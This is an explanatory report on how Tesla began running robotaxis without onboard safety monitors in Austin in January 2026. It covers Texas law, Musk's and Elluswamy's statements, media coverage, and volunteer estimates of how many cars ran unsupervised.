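# How Tesla structured its January 2026 unsupervised robotaxi launch in Austin

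## What was Tesla's Austin robotaxi service before January 2026?

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, using its own cars, which riders book through a phone app. For the first seven months, every car that picked up paying passengers also carried a Tesla employee, called a safety monitor, who watched the road and could stop the car. On 22 January 2026, Tesla began sending out a few cars without a monitor.

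### The June 2025 launch

Tesla started with about ten Model Y sport utility vehicles and chose the riders itself. Most were influencers who post favourably about the company, and Fortune found that most of those had travelled to Austin for the occasion. They paid a flat $4.20 a ride. According to terms that some riders shared, reported in *Tesla Launches Long-Promised Robotaxi Service for Select Riders* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal, the cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, did not go to the airport, and might stop running in bad weather.

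The cars also stayed inside the service area, which is where Tesla allows the service as a whole to pick up and drop off riders. At launch it covered around 30 square miles of south Austin, where Tesla had done extra mapping and testing, according to *Whoopsie! Uh oh! Here’s all of Tesla Robotaxi’s goofs and gaffes* from Electrek, an electric-car news site that is often harshly critical of Tesla. Tesla first enlarged the area about three weeks later.

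Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, posted a picture of the control room from the first day. Fortune reported that a screen in the picture showed 112 rides and 499 miles, or about eleven rides per car if all ten cars were in use. Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* describes riders who saw several driverless cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, pass by while they waited for a Tesla.

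### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Reuters' *Tesla rolls out robotaxis in Texas test* (2025) described the launch as the first time Teslas without human drivers had carried paying riders. That was true in that nobody sat behind the wheel, but whether the cars were driverless in the engineering sense is a harder question that requires defining some terms.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into numbered levels. At Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person in the driver's seat must constantly watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. At Level 4, the software does all of the driving within set limits, such as a mapped area or fair weather, and nobody has to be ready to take over.

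Tesla sells its customers a driving package called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a Level 2 system despite its name. Tesla confirmed this in a February 2026 filing to a California regulator, stating that the version in its San Francisco Bay Area cars needs a licensed driver at the wheel, ready to intervene (DSHR's Blog, 2026). The Austin robotaxis run a variant of FSD. Before the launch, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted that they would need no safety drivers. Fortune pointed out at the time that this implied a leap from Level 2 to Level 4.

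Tesla called the Austin variant "unsupervised" from the start, which has caused much confusion because an employee sat in the front of every car and supervised it. The summary at the head of Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* lists a quarter of a million "unsupervised" miles in Austin, from a period when every paying ride there had a monitor. In the narrower sense that matters for January 2026, an unsupervised robotaxi has no employee inside, though people may still be watching it from another car or a control room.

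Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, thinks a robotaxi with a monitor in the passenger seat was ordinary Level 2 FSD with the supervisor moved one seat across. The levels depend on what the car needs from the human, wherever the human sits. A car that needs an employee to catch its mistakes has therefore not shown that it works at Level 4, even if, as Tesla's supporters could argue, a person with no steering wheel is hardly a driver. The evidence for whether these cars needed one is what the monitors did.

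### What the safety monitor could do

At first, outsiders had to guess what controls the safety monitor had. Engadget noticed that in many videos the monitor kept a hand on a grip to the right of the passenger seat, which might have held emergency controls. The car's screens also had buttons marked "pull over" and "stop in lane", and one for calling support. Riders could press these too.

Electrek collected riders' accounts of two incidents in the first three days in which the monitor intervened. In one, a robotaxi was heading for a parking spot when a UPS truck ahead of it stopped and began to reverse. The monitor already had a finger over "stop in lane" and pressed it when the car seemed unlikely to stop by itself. In the other, a robotaxi had just dropped off its rider and nearly drove into a parked car on its way out of the lot. The monitor stopped it, then apparently got out, walked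 round and drove it away by hand.

The monitor could therefore mostly just stop the car, and had to change seats to steer it around a problem. On slow city streets this is tolerable, because a car that stops in its lane is usually just a nuisance. In July, a robotaxi drove towards an oncoming train. Elias Martinez, who hosts a volunteer project that tracks FSD's performance, argued in Fortune (2025) that the near miss showed why Tesla could not yet remove the monitors.

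On 1 September 2025 Tesla extended the service to freeways, and on those trips the monitor moved to the driver's seat. In a post on X quoted by ArenaEV, Tesla called this "a self-imposed cautious first step" and said it applied only to trips with highway driving. The explanation seems plausible, because a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger, so a person with a wheel and pedals is a much better safeguard there than a stop button.

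Lambert suspected another motive. In Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*, he noted that a new Texas law on automated vehicles, Senate Bill 2807, took effect the same day. The law requires companies to get state authorisation before carrying passengers without a human driver. He reasoned that putting an employee at the wheel would drop the car back to Level 2 and so exempt it from the law.

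Tesla's own explanation for moving monitors to the driver's seat fits the facts better than a legal motive, although the wording of the law gives a legal motive some support. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires authorisation only for commercial trips "without a human driver", and it defines a human driver as someone in the car who controls all or part of the driving. A monitor at the wheel fits that definition far better than one with a stop button. But the bill's closing section postponed the duty to comply, and authorisation did not become compulsory until 28 May 2026, almost nine months after the monitors changed seats. A legal motive would also have put monitors at the wheel on every trip, but Tesla did this only for freeway trips.

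### What Texas law required

Like Lambert, Smart Cities Dive took 1 September 2025 as the deadline. It reported at the launch that the new rules would apply from that date and that Tesla would have to meet them before it could run without a human driver. Some state lawmakers had asked Tesla to wait until then. If the date had been right, Tesla would have needed a state authorisation to lawfully remove its monitors in January 2026, but in fact it needed very little.

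In January 2026, the rules for the car itself still came from Senate Bill 2205, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2017. The act allowed a car to drive itself on Texas roads with or without anyone inside, provided it was capable of obeying traffic law, carried a recording device, met federal safety standards, had a Texas registration and title, and carried as much insurance as any other car. The act did not require driverless cars to have a permit or pass a test, and it barred cities, including Austin, from adding their own rules. If the software broke a traffic law, the owner of the driving system was legally the driver.

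The ride-hailing part of Senate Bill 2807 did take effect on 1 September 2025. Since then, companies that sell app-booked rides in automated vehicles have needed the same state permit as Uber and Lyft, under the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 2402. Transportation Network and Delivery Network Companies*. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in early August that Tesla Robotaxi LLC already held the permit.

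Authorisation for driverless vehicles took longer because two state bodies first had to write rules for it, and companies then had 90 days to comply. The last of the rules took effect on 27 February 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The 90 days from that date end on 28 May.

Since then a company has had to declare in writing that its cars meet the older conditions and can reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop when the driving software fails. It must also give the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for police, firefighters and ambulance crews, covering things such as how to tow the car and reach a support specialist while it is on the road. The department keeps a list of each company's active vehicles, and the first official count of Tesla's Texas fleet later came from that list. Running a commercial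 driverless service without the authorisation is now a misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence.

All of this still relies on the company's own statements. The department has to approve a complete application, and the statute doesn't require a driving test or a crash record. The state mainly gained the power to act afterwards. It can suspend, restrict or revoke an authorisation when a car's operation has caused serious injury or is likely to, though it normally has to give the company time to fix the problem first.

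Tesla Robotaxi LLC received its authorisation on 14 May 2026, according to the copy of the state record in Platform Aeronaut's *Tesla Robotaxi* (2026). By then it had been carrying passengers without monitors for almost four months. That was legal, which means no Texas agency had to approve the January launch in advance and Tesla could choose when to start.

### Musk's targets for 2025

Musk had given timelines for expanding the service all year. At the launch, he spoke of starting with ten to twenty cars and reaching a thousand within a few months. On the earnings call of 23 July 2025, he said Tesla would "probably" offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of the year, once it had regulatory approval and had proved its safety, Fortune (2025) reported.

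Musk said in September that the monitors would be gone from the Austin cars by the end of the year. On the October earnings call he narrowed this slightly, to no safety drivers in "at least large parts of Austin" by year-end, according to the Webull transcript. On the All-In podcast on 31 October, he said the fleet would reach 500 cars in Austin and more than 1,000 in the Bay Area by the same deadline. Teslarati's *Tesla to ramp to 500 Robotaxis in Austin, 1,000 in Bay Area* and The Driven's *Tesla to add more than 1,000 cars to its Robotaxi fleet* (2025) both reported these figures, though Teslarati tends to favor Tesla.

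Musk kept none of these promises on time. In mid-December Tesla was still offering rides only in Austin and the Bay Area, with an employee in every car that took paying passengers. Musk later lowered the figure of 500, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). He had missed such dates before, having said in 2019 that owners would be able to use their Teslas as robotaxis by 2020. The promise about monitors came closest to being kept on time, but how close depends on what happened in December.

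### Empty cars and employee rides in December

Early that month, at an event held by his AI company xAI, Musk said that unsupervised driving was "pretty much solved" and that Austin would have robotaxis without monitors in about three weeks. On 14 December an X user posted a video of an empty Model Y driving through Austin, and Musk confirmed that "testing is underway with no occupant in the car." Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi spotted without a safety driver in Austin* called this real progress but also "a terrifying leap of faith", because Tesla had published no detailed safety data and its cars had been crashing even with monitors aboard. Kothari (2025), in *Tesla Is Finally Letting Robotaxis Drive Solo In Austin*, noted the next day that the cars open to paying passengers still had human supervisors.

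About a week later, people began riding in the test cars. Musk wrote that a Tesla with no monitor had taken him around Austin on a Sunday "with perfect driving" while he sat in the front passenger seat, where the monitor would normally have been. Elluswamy posted a video of his own ride. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla’s Elon Musk and AI Head Ashok Elluswamy test Unsupervised FSD (video)* (2025) includes both posts.

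Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxis Start Offering Unsupervised Rides in Austin* went much further, reporting around 21 December that members of the public could now ride with nobody in the front seats. Its main example was Phil Duan, whom it called a Tesla enthusiast, and it also mentioned a rider who had brought a cat.

This was almost certainly a mistake. In his post, which the article quotes, Duan says he was riding along in "unsupervised FSD testing", which would be an odd description of a taxi trip that anyone could book. The cat also appears in *Issue 392* of Tesletter, a newsletter for Tesla owners, which identifies the people filming themselves in the back seats as Tesla's AI engineers and describes the rides as an experience "for employees". Duan was very probably one of those engineers.

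Tesla had removed the safety monitors from some cars by Musk's deadline, but paying customers could not ride in one of those cars until 22 January 2026. A Teslarati article, reposted as Briefly's *Tesla Robotaxi ride-hailing without a Safety Monitor proves to be difficult*, acknowledges that Tesla removed the monitors before the end of 2025 "but only to company employees". Electrek, which rarely agrees with Teslarati about Tesla, came to the same conclusion in January in a much less friendly tone.

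## What did Tesla announce on 22 January 2026, and what did it promise?

Tesla announced the change in short posts on X. Musk wrote that robotaxi drives without a monitor had begun. Elluswamy added that only a few cars would run this way at first and that their share of the fleet would grow. He gave no number, date or target for this promise, so it would be hard to show that Tesla had broken it.

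### The posts on X

Musk spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, earlier that Thursday. Quartz (2026) reported that he called self-driving cars "essentially a solved problem" and predicted that robotaxis would be "very widespread" in the US by the end of the year.

The news from Austin came from a passenger, an X user called TSLA99T, who posted a video with the words "I am in a robotaxi without safety monitor." Gizmodo (2026) describes the video as a view from the back seat of a Tesla stopped at a red light, with nobody behind the wheel. The first known public rider was not a typical member of the public, because TSLA99T is a former Tesla AI engineer, according to Tesla North's *Tesla's Robotaxi Is Now Publicly Driving With Nobody Inside*.

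Musk shared the video and wrote, "Just started Tesla Robotaxi drives in Austin with no safety monitor in the car." He congratulated Tesla's AI team and used the rest of the post to recruit, saying that AI for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would be 100 times harder than AI for cars. *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, has the full text of the post.

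Elluswamy shared the same clip with his own statement, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* (2026), so the video must have come before both executives' posts. Musk probably posted first, since Electrek and others treated Elluswamy's statement as a clarification of Musk's. Both posts were out by 1:38 p.m. in Austin, judging by the time stamp on Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

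Reporters gave Elluswamy several titles that week, including head of AI and vice president of self-driving. The transcript of Tesla's next earnings call, in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026), lists him as vice president of AI software. He was a founding member of the team behind Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, according to Asianet Newsable. His choice of words deserves some attention because he ran the work the launch depended on.

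### What Elluswamy's statement committed Tesla to

Elluswamy began by writing that rides without monitors were "now publicly available in Austin." The December rides, by contrast, were for employees. Levin (2026), in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years*, took "publicly available" as confirmation that the public could now get rides without monitors.

The phrase commits Tesla to carrying at least some people who don't work for it, but it doesn't mean that anyone could book a ride, let alone request a car without a monitor. Tesla was still using waitlists and had not fully opened the service to the public, according to TechYes' *Tesla robotaxi unsupervised austin texas safety monitor* (2026). Elluswamy also didn't say whether the riders were paying. Gizmodo could not tell whether TSLA99T had paid, and asked Tesla whether any paying customer had received an unsupervised ride.

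On the 28 January earnings call, Musk described the first trips as "randomly selected paid rides." Elluswamy said on the same call that "some customers took rides last week." Neither gave a count, and Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear how many unsupervised rides had taken place.

Elluswamy said Tesla was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles." That normally means at least two or three and probably fewer than ten, but it did not commit Tesla to keeping a minimum number on the road. Because he gave no starting number, outsiders had no official baseline for measuring growth. He also did not mention that Tesla employees followed at least some of these cars in other Teslas.

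Elluswamy wrote that the unsupervised cars would be "mixed in with the broader robotaxi fleet with safety monitors." This is the most candid part of the statement, because it makes clear that most robotaxis would still carry an employee. The statement doesn't explain how a rider would get one type of car or the other, or whether both types could drive in the same places.

He probably meant the Austin fleet, since the sentence before it is about Austin, though this is slightly unclear. Six days later, Musk combined Austin with the Bay Area when he discussed fleet size. Including the Bay Area cars, which all had drivers, makes the unsupervised share much smaller.

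The promise comes at the end: "the ratio will increase over time." In context, this must mean the ratio of unsupervised cars to monitored ones. If 3 cars in a fleet of 30 have no monitor, Tesla could double that 10% share by taking the monitors out of three more cars. It could also double the share by parking 15 of the monitored cars, which would leave 3 unsupervised cars out of 15 and give riders no additional driverless service. A rising ratio is good evidence of progress only if the number of unsupervised cars rises too.

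Elluswamy gave no deadline beyond "over time" and no target share. He also didn't say what the cars would have to achieve before Tesla added more, such as a number of miles without a crash. The share could fall for months and then rise slightly, and his statement would still be true, so Tesla would more or less have to give up on unsupervised rides to break the promise.

A vague promise was still better than a precise one that Tesla had no basis for, as many of Musk's promises in 2025 had been. Tesla may not have known yet how quickly it could safely remove the monitors, but even then it could have published the conditions for removing them without guessing a date.

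In Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*, Lambert wrote that if most cars still had monitors six months later, this would show where the technology really stood. In August, about seven months after the announcement, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that outsiders had reason to think the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors.

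Lambert also argued that a gradual start contradicted Musk's claim in December that unsupervised driving was "pretty much solved," because if it were, Tesla would remove all the monitors. But a company with excellent software might still begin with a few cars, since serious failures are rare and only show up over many miles. Lambert himself called the gradual approach more responsible than Musk's promises. Tesla's decision to keep paying employees to sit in the other cars is harder to reconcile with "solved."

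On the earnings call, Elluswamy said Tesla had expanded the monitored fleet so that, without waiting for the unsupervised software, it could learn about problems such as charging. That explains why Tesla would want a large fleet before the software was ready, but not why the cars needed monitors, except that the software was not yet good enough to go without them everywhere.

### Musk's post and the headlines

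Musk's post left out everything in Elluswamy's second sentence. Someone who read only Musk's post would learn that drives without a monitor had started, but not that most of the fleet was unchanged. What the post did say was accurate. The Drive (2026) called Musk "quite literal" because there was no monitor in the car, though employees were in the car behind.

Reuters' first report, *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without safety monitors in Austin* (Sriram, 2026), was a single sentence relaying the claim in Musk's post, too short to mention the cars that kept their monitors. Other outlets claimed more than Musk had. Most people would read the headline of BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* as referring to all of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, and in that sense it is wrong.

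Some writers made this mistake even though they had seen Elluswamy's statement. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, wrote that Tesla had removed the "safety measure" of an onboard monitor, then quoted Elluswamy saying that most of the fleet still had one. Tesla North wrote that the change made the service "truly autonomous," although the same article mentions that only a handful of cars were involved.

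Two outlets avoided the problem with a few words. CBT News included "limited" in its headline, *Tesla begins limited driverless Robotaxi service in Austin*. Bloomberg News explained in a subheading to *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) that the ratio of cars without monitors would increase over time.

### The share price and the timing

Tesla's shares rose 4% on the news to close at $449.36, which Asianet Newsable described as their best session in two months. Shares in Uber and Lyft, which compete with robotaxis for riders, fell more than 3% during the day before recovering some of the loss, according to Claims Journal.

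The Austin posts probably explain only part of Tesla's gain. The S&P 500 also rose 0.55% and the Nasdaq 0.91%, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Tesla was already up 2% when Asianet Newsable reported on Musk's Davos remarks, in an article that seems to predate the news from Austin. But Bloomberg reported that the shares reached their session high after Musk's post, so the post very likely had an effect.

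Analysts were less enthusiastic than investors. Morgan Stanley called the removal of the safety driver pivotal for Tesla's approach, which relies on cameras without the laser sensors Waymo uses. But the bank kept its price target at $425, about 5% below the closing share price.

Tesla published its quarterly results six days later, on 28 January. In Electrek's *Tesla's 'unsupervised' Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026), Lambert called the launch "another marketing stunt" and argued that the timing was no coincidence. Tesla had just had another year of falling vehicle sales, he wrote, and "the stock needed a boost." He noted that the launch also followed Musk's appearance at Davos and came two days before an ice storm that made it harder for riders to check Tesla's claims.

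The earnings date is the strongest evidence for this argument. Tesla reports results four times a year, so a launch date picked at random would have about a one in fifteen chance of falling in the six days before a report. Tesla also had bad news to offset, as its quarterly revenue was down 3% from the year before, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). But Musk had missed his year-end deadline by three weeks, so he had strong reason to launch as soon as he could, regardless of the earnings date.

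The storm is much weaker evidence. If Tesla wanted publicity, it would presumably have preferred a week of good weather and many videos from happy riders to two days of service followed by a shutdown, which mostly gave critics something to write about.

Even if Tesla chose the date to please investors, the launch could still be real, since companies can time real products to suit their share price. Lambert went further and compared the launch to Tesla's driverless delivery of a car to a customer in June 2025, which he described as a one-time demonstration "never to be repeated." That comparison turned out to be wrong, because Bonk was describing a continuing and larger unsupervised service seven months later.

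### The forecasts of 28 January

Tesla's written summary of the quarter was more careful than Musk's post. The company wrote that it "began removing safety monitor from customer rides in January," according to a copy of its post on SocialPruf. Shareholders could at least infer from "began" that the removal was unfinished.

On the call that afternoon, Musk said Tesla was being "very cautious" because it wanted no injuries or serious accidents, but that investors would "see the amount of autonomy increase dramatically, I think, every month, essentially." This is faster than Elluswamy's "over time," but no easier to check, because Musk didn't say whether "amount of autonomy" referred to cars, rides, miles or cities.

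He was more specific about territory, saying he expected fully autonomous Teslas in "somewhere between a quarter and half of the United States" by the end of 2026, if regulators approved, or at least in dozens of major cities. This forecast was slightly smaller than his July 2025 one, and its deadline was a year later.

Shareholders had also asked what was holding back the expansion, suggesting possibilities that included the safety of the software and a shortage of people to monitor the cars. Elluswamy replied that Tesla had worked through "a long tail of issues," meaning many rare problems, by the end of 2025. He did not say which constraint mattered most, so investors did not learn from him what had to change before the ratio could rise.

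Musk also forecast the fleet's growth when a shareholder asked Tesla to confirm a public estimate of 200 robotaxis. He said that "well over 500" were carrying paying customers across the Bay Area and Austin. After Elluswamy remarked that cars come and go with demand, Musk added, "This will probably, you know, double every month type of thing."

In Musk's forecast of doubling, "this" most naturally refers to the 500 cars, nearly all of which had an employee inside. Tesla could have met the forecast by hiring more drivers in California without removing another monitor in Austin. If the whole fleet had doubled while the number of unsupervised cars stayed the same, the unsupervised share would have halved. So the forecast doesn't support Elluswamy's promise about the ratio.

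Taken literally, the forecast was also very ambitious. Five hundred cars that double every month become 64,000 by the end of August and just over a million by the end of December. Morgan Stanley, which Asianet Newsable said expected significant progress from Tesla, was forecasting 1,000 robotaxis by the end of the year, which would take only one doubling. Musk was speaking loosely, and his phrase "type of thing" suggests that he knew it.

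The forecast looks less absurd if it applies only to unsupervised cars. A fleet of three that doubled every month would reach 384 cars by the end of August. In early September, The Texas Tribune (2026), citing the independent website Robotaxi Tracker, reported that Tesla had more than 200 unsupervised robotaxis across the cities it serves in Texas and Florida.

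## How many cars ran without a monitor, and how did the mixed fleet work?

In late January 2026, probably only one or two of the roughly 45 cars in Tesla's Austin fleet ran without a monitor. Far fewer than 45 were on the road at any one time. These are outsiders' estimates, mostly from a volunteer website, because Tesla published no count for Austin.

### Counts for late January 2026

Molla's *The vast majority of Tesla Robotaxi rides in Austin* reports that observers at the time estimated that only two of roughly 45 Austin robotaxis were running without monitors. Some months later, InsideEVs reported, based on Robotaxi Tracker data, that a single car did all the unsupervised driving on 22 January itself.

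Both could be right, because a second car may have started a day or two later or gone unnoticed at first. Elluswamy's phrase "a few unsupervised vehicles" also suggests more than one. Tesla may have had three or four such cars that week without anyone photographing them all, but no count from the time is close to ten.

Estimates of the whole Austin fleet range from about 30 to 50 cars. On launch day, Electrek reported "30-some cars" and Tesla North around 50. Electrek's number was probably out of date, since it relied on a December count of 32. The fleet seems to have been growing. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Appears to Have 29 Robotaxis in Operation in Austin* (2025) gave a count of 29 for 1 December, and by mid-February Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ status check* reported roughly 42 cars listed on Robotaxi Tracker. A reasonable estimate for late January is about 45, give or take five or so.

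Most of those cars were not out at the same time. The December count came from Ethan McKanna, an engineering student at Texas A&M who runs Robotaxi Tracker. He called his estimate of how many cars were running a "best guess" in Electrek's *Tesla’s Robotaxi project in Austin is much smaller than Musk claims* (2025). Someone who had watched the depot told him that one to five cars were out at a time, and McKanna kept getting the same car when he booked rides. Electrek put the number at fewer than ten and repeated that figure in January.

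These guesses look too low given Tesla's mileage. Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* lists the company's official totals for paid miles in Austin as 250,000 by 22 October and 650,000 by 28 January. That is 400,000 miles in 98 days, or about 4,100 a day. Five cars would have had to average 34 miles per hour without ever stopping, even to charge. Ten cars would have had to average 17 miles per hour, which is conceivable but leaves almost no time for charging or waiting. If Tesla's totals are right, it must often have had more than ten cars on the road, though probably less than half the fleet.

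Even Teslarati, which usually takes Tesla's side, complained in *Tesla expands Robotaxi geofence, but not the garage* that the company had never revealed how many cars it used in Austin. Tesla had spoken of 10 to 20 cars at the June launch, and in late August it said it had increased the number by 50 percent, which would put the fleet at 15 to 30 cars.

In its January shareholder letter, Tesla said only that it had begun removing monitors "on a limited basis," Electrek reported. Texas released the first official count at the end of May, when new state rules took effect, listing 42 Tesla robotaxis, according to Bloomberg Government. That figure covers the whole state four months after the launch, so it can't confirm any estimate for January.

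### How Robotaxi Tracker counts cars

Nearly every independent figure for Tesla's fleet comes from McKanna's site, Robotaxi Tracker. Its *Live Fleet Data and Wait Times* lists The New York Times, Business Insider and The Verge among the outlets that have cited it. The site collects licence plates, which show how many different cars exist, and waiting times, which roughly indicate how many are working.

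Volunteers who spot a robotaxi submit its plate number with at least one photo, and an administrator checks the format, the photo and whether the car is already on the list. The site then records when people first and last saw the car. Riders can also log their trips, with a screenshot or photo as proof.

McKanna collects the waiting times automatically by requesting the estimates that Tesla's app gives riders before they book. In December, his server did this every five minutes for about ten points in Austin. He counted the service as available at a point if the app returned a number of minutes, and as unavailable if it returned "high service demand" or an error. By this measure, the Austin service was unavailable about 60% of the time over one week that month.

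The plate list can overstate the size of the fleet. The site's growth chart for Tesla adds each car on the day someone first saw it and never subtracts one, so the total includes retired cars. This mattered in January, when Tesla seems to have been replacing older Model Ys with new ones that had extra hardware. Each replacement would raise the total by one without enlarging the fleet. Electrek thought replacements explained most of the "new" robotaxis that appeared that month.

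The running total can mislead. In spring 2026, Voronoi's *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Is Nearly 100 Cars in One City* used it to claim that Tesla had about 97 vehicles "operating" in Austin, but soon afterwards Texas listed 42 for the entire state.

The list can also miss cars, since it contains only those that someone has reported. The site's main count excludes test vehicles, including cars that drive without a monitor but are not yet open to the public. A car that moved from employee rides in December to paying customers in January could therefore have stayed in the test category until an administrator learned of the change.

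Counting only recently sighted cars removes the retired ones, but the total depends on the period chosen. Carscoops reported in May 2026 that 34 cars had been active across Tesla's whole robotaxi service in the past week, against 92 in the past 30 days. The counts differed partly because Tesla was withdrawing cars from the Bay Area, but volunteers also need time to come across every car. An investors' forum post, *Tracking Tesla's Progress on Autonomy and Robotics* (2026), estimated that it took about 28 days of sightings to be 95% confident of having seen the whole active fleet. A weekly count will therefore miss some working cars, while a monthly count will include some that Tesla has already withdrawn.

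Volunteers probably found nearly all of the unsupervised cars in Austin eventually, judging by another forum post, *Autonomous vehicle predictions 2026*. Riders had logged 342 unsupervised rides in 90 days, but the site had only about 28 plates for these cars. If 50 cars had shared those rides evenly, each would have appeared about seven times, and the chance of any particular car never appearing would have been about one in a thousand. The same reasoning doesn't work for launch week, when riders had reported very few unsupervised rides.

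The waiting times have a different weakness, which is that they may miss cars carrying passengers. By April 2026 the site was using them to estimate how many cars were active. For example, if the app shows a wait of no more than three minutes at two places ten miles apart, at least two cars must be out. The site applies this logic to all its points, works out a low and a high number, and publishes a figure in between. But a short wait mainly indicates a free car nearby, so the site describes the result as a minimum. The missed cars may also explain why the early guesses of fewer than ten cars don't fit Tesla's mileage.

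### Musk's "well over 500" vehicles

Musk's 28 January figure of "well over 500" vehicles is more than ten times any estimate for Austin because it also counted cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. Electrek's *Musk says Tesla could have 2 million robotaxis in a year* objected that adding the two fleets together makes little sense because the services work differently. Every Bay Area car had an employee in the driver's seat, and Tesla could not legally offer the public driverless taxi rides in California (EVXL, *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*, 2026).

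Some coverage did not make this distinction. In *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI*, Mathews (2026) reported in one sentence that Tesla was operating 500 robotaxis across Austin and San Francisco and was giving rides in Austin with no safety driver, but did not mention that the California cars all had drivers.

Musk's figure may not have been right even for both areas combined. Volunteer trackers had found about 200 cars, roughly 45 in Austin and 155 in the Bay Area. With about 45 in Austin, the Bay Area would have needed at least 455 to match Musk's figure. The volunteers may have missed many cars there, or Musk may have counted every car that had ever carried a paying customer.

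Tesla had registered enough cars for a fleet of 500. By December, its Bay Area service had 1,655 registered vehicles and 798 registered drivers, according to Briefly's *Tesla has registered more than 1,000 new vehicles for its 'Robotaxi' fleet*, which summarises a Business Insider report. Registration only means that Tesla is allowed to use a car. If all 798 drivers worked 40 hours a week, they could keep about 190 cars on the road around the clock. Tesla may have hired more drivers since then, because it doesn't have to update the state each time. So it is plausible that 500 cars took turns carrying customers, but much less likely that 500 were working at any one time.

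A California official confirmed to Electrek that Tesla's service there is exempt from the reports that companies with driverless permits must file, so the state's records can't show how many cars ran without a monitor.

The dispute hardly matters for the Austin launch, because even if Tesla had 500 cars, two unsupervised ones would be only 0.4% of them. Electrek also noted that Musk had promised 500 cars for Austin alone by the end of 2025. Someone who remembered the promise but not the details could easily have concluded that he had kept it a month late.

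### Three different shares

The unsupervised share of the service can mean the share of cars ever seen, cars active at a given hour, or rides. These figures can differ several-fold on the same day. The "ratio" that Elluswamy promised to raise referred to cars, not rides.

The estimate of two in 45 shows how much they can differ. Suppose each monitored car, of which there were 43, worked ten hours a day and gave two rides an hour. Suppose the two unsupervised cars worked four hours a day and gave one ride an hour, because they could accept only trips inside a smaller zone. These hours and ride rates are invented, but the total would fit Tesla's reported mileage if the average ride were a little under five miles.

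| | Unsupervised cars | Monitored cars | Unsupervised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in the fleet | 2 | 43 | 4.4% |
| Hours worked per day, all cars | 8 | 430 | 1.8% |
| Rides per day | 8 | 860 | 0.9% |

In this example, 4.4% of the cars give about 0.9% of the rides. The shorter hours account for about three quarters of the drop in percentage points, and the smaller zone for the rest. A rider inside the zone would have a better than 0.9% chance of getting an unsupervised car, and a rider outside it would have none. Under conditions like these, it is not surprising that the Tesla enthusiast David Moss could take dozens of rides without getting one.

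The unsupervised share of active cars would change through the day. On average, about 18 monitored cars would be out. If both unsupervised cars worked the same four hours, they would make up about 10% of the cars on the road during that time and none during the other 20 hours. An accurate count during those four hours could therefore show a share more than twice the 4.4% for the whole fleet.

Counting every car ever seen can also overstate the unsupervised share. In early March, the forum post that gave the 28-day estimate listed eight unsupervised cars among the 89 robotaxis that had ever entered service, or 9%. But only one of the eight was still running, while 45 robotaxis had been in service within the past month, so the current share was about 2%.

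The share of rides without a monitor matters most to customers. Molla reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies took 15 rides in Austin around the end of February, and that two had no monitor. That is 13%, but with so few rides the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

In August, all 170 rides that people logged in Austin over two weeks were unsupervised, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. If the logged rides were typical, very likely no more than about 2% of all rides still had a monitor, so Tesla had probably stopped running a mixed fleet by then.

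### Why Tesla ran a mixed fleet

In January, Tesla ran cars with and without monitors as one service with one app. The main advantage was that it could test a few cars without a monitor and keep carrying passengers in the others. If it found a problem with the unsupervised cars, it could put the monitors back or park them, and most riders would notice no difference. If it had switched the whole fleet at once, a serious fault would have meant closing the service or finding dozens of monitors at short notice.

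A small start also limits the damage a hidden fault can do. Lambert noted in his launch-day article that Waymo had also removed its safety drivers gradually, though he suspected Tesla was mainly after publicity.

Two cars produce very little data, though. If they drove a combined eight hours a day at ten miles per hour, they would need about 34 years to cover a million miles. Most of what Tesla learned about its software in Austin that winter must have come from the monitored cars, which drove thousands of miles a day. Each time a monitor stopped a car, Tesla gained an example of something the software might have got wrong. This is a good reason to keep a large monitored fleet while testing a small unsupervised one, whether or not Lambert is right about the publicity.

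The obvious cost of monitors is wages. Tesla has run the Austin service day and night since 11 December 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker. Keeping one monitored car on the road for all 168 hours of a week takes just over four full-time employees, and keeping 18 cars on the road takes about 76. Removing the monitors from two cars that worked four hours a day would save less than two full-time jobs. Tesla didn't save even that at first, because employees followed the two cars in other vehicles.

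With $24.9 billion in quarterly revenue, Tesla could easily afford seventy-six salaries, though they are a large expense for a service with a few dozen cars. On the January earnings call, finance chief Vaibhav Taneja said the costs of the robotaxi business were "not material" and that revenue and cost per mile were not yet meaningful to discuss, according to MarketBeat.

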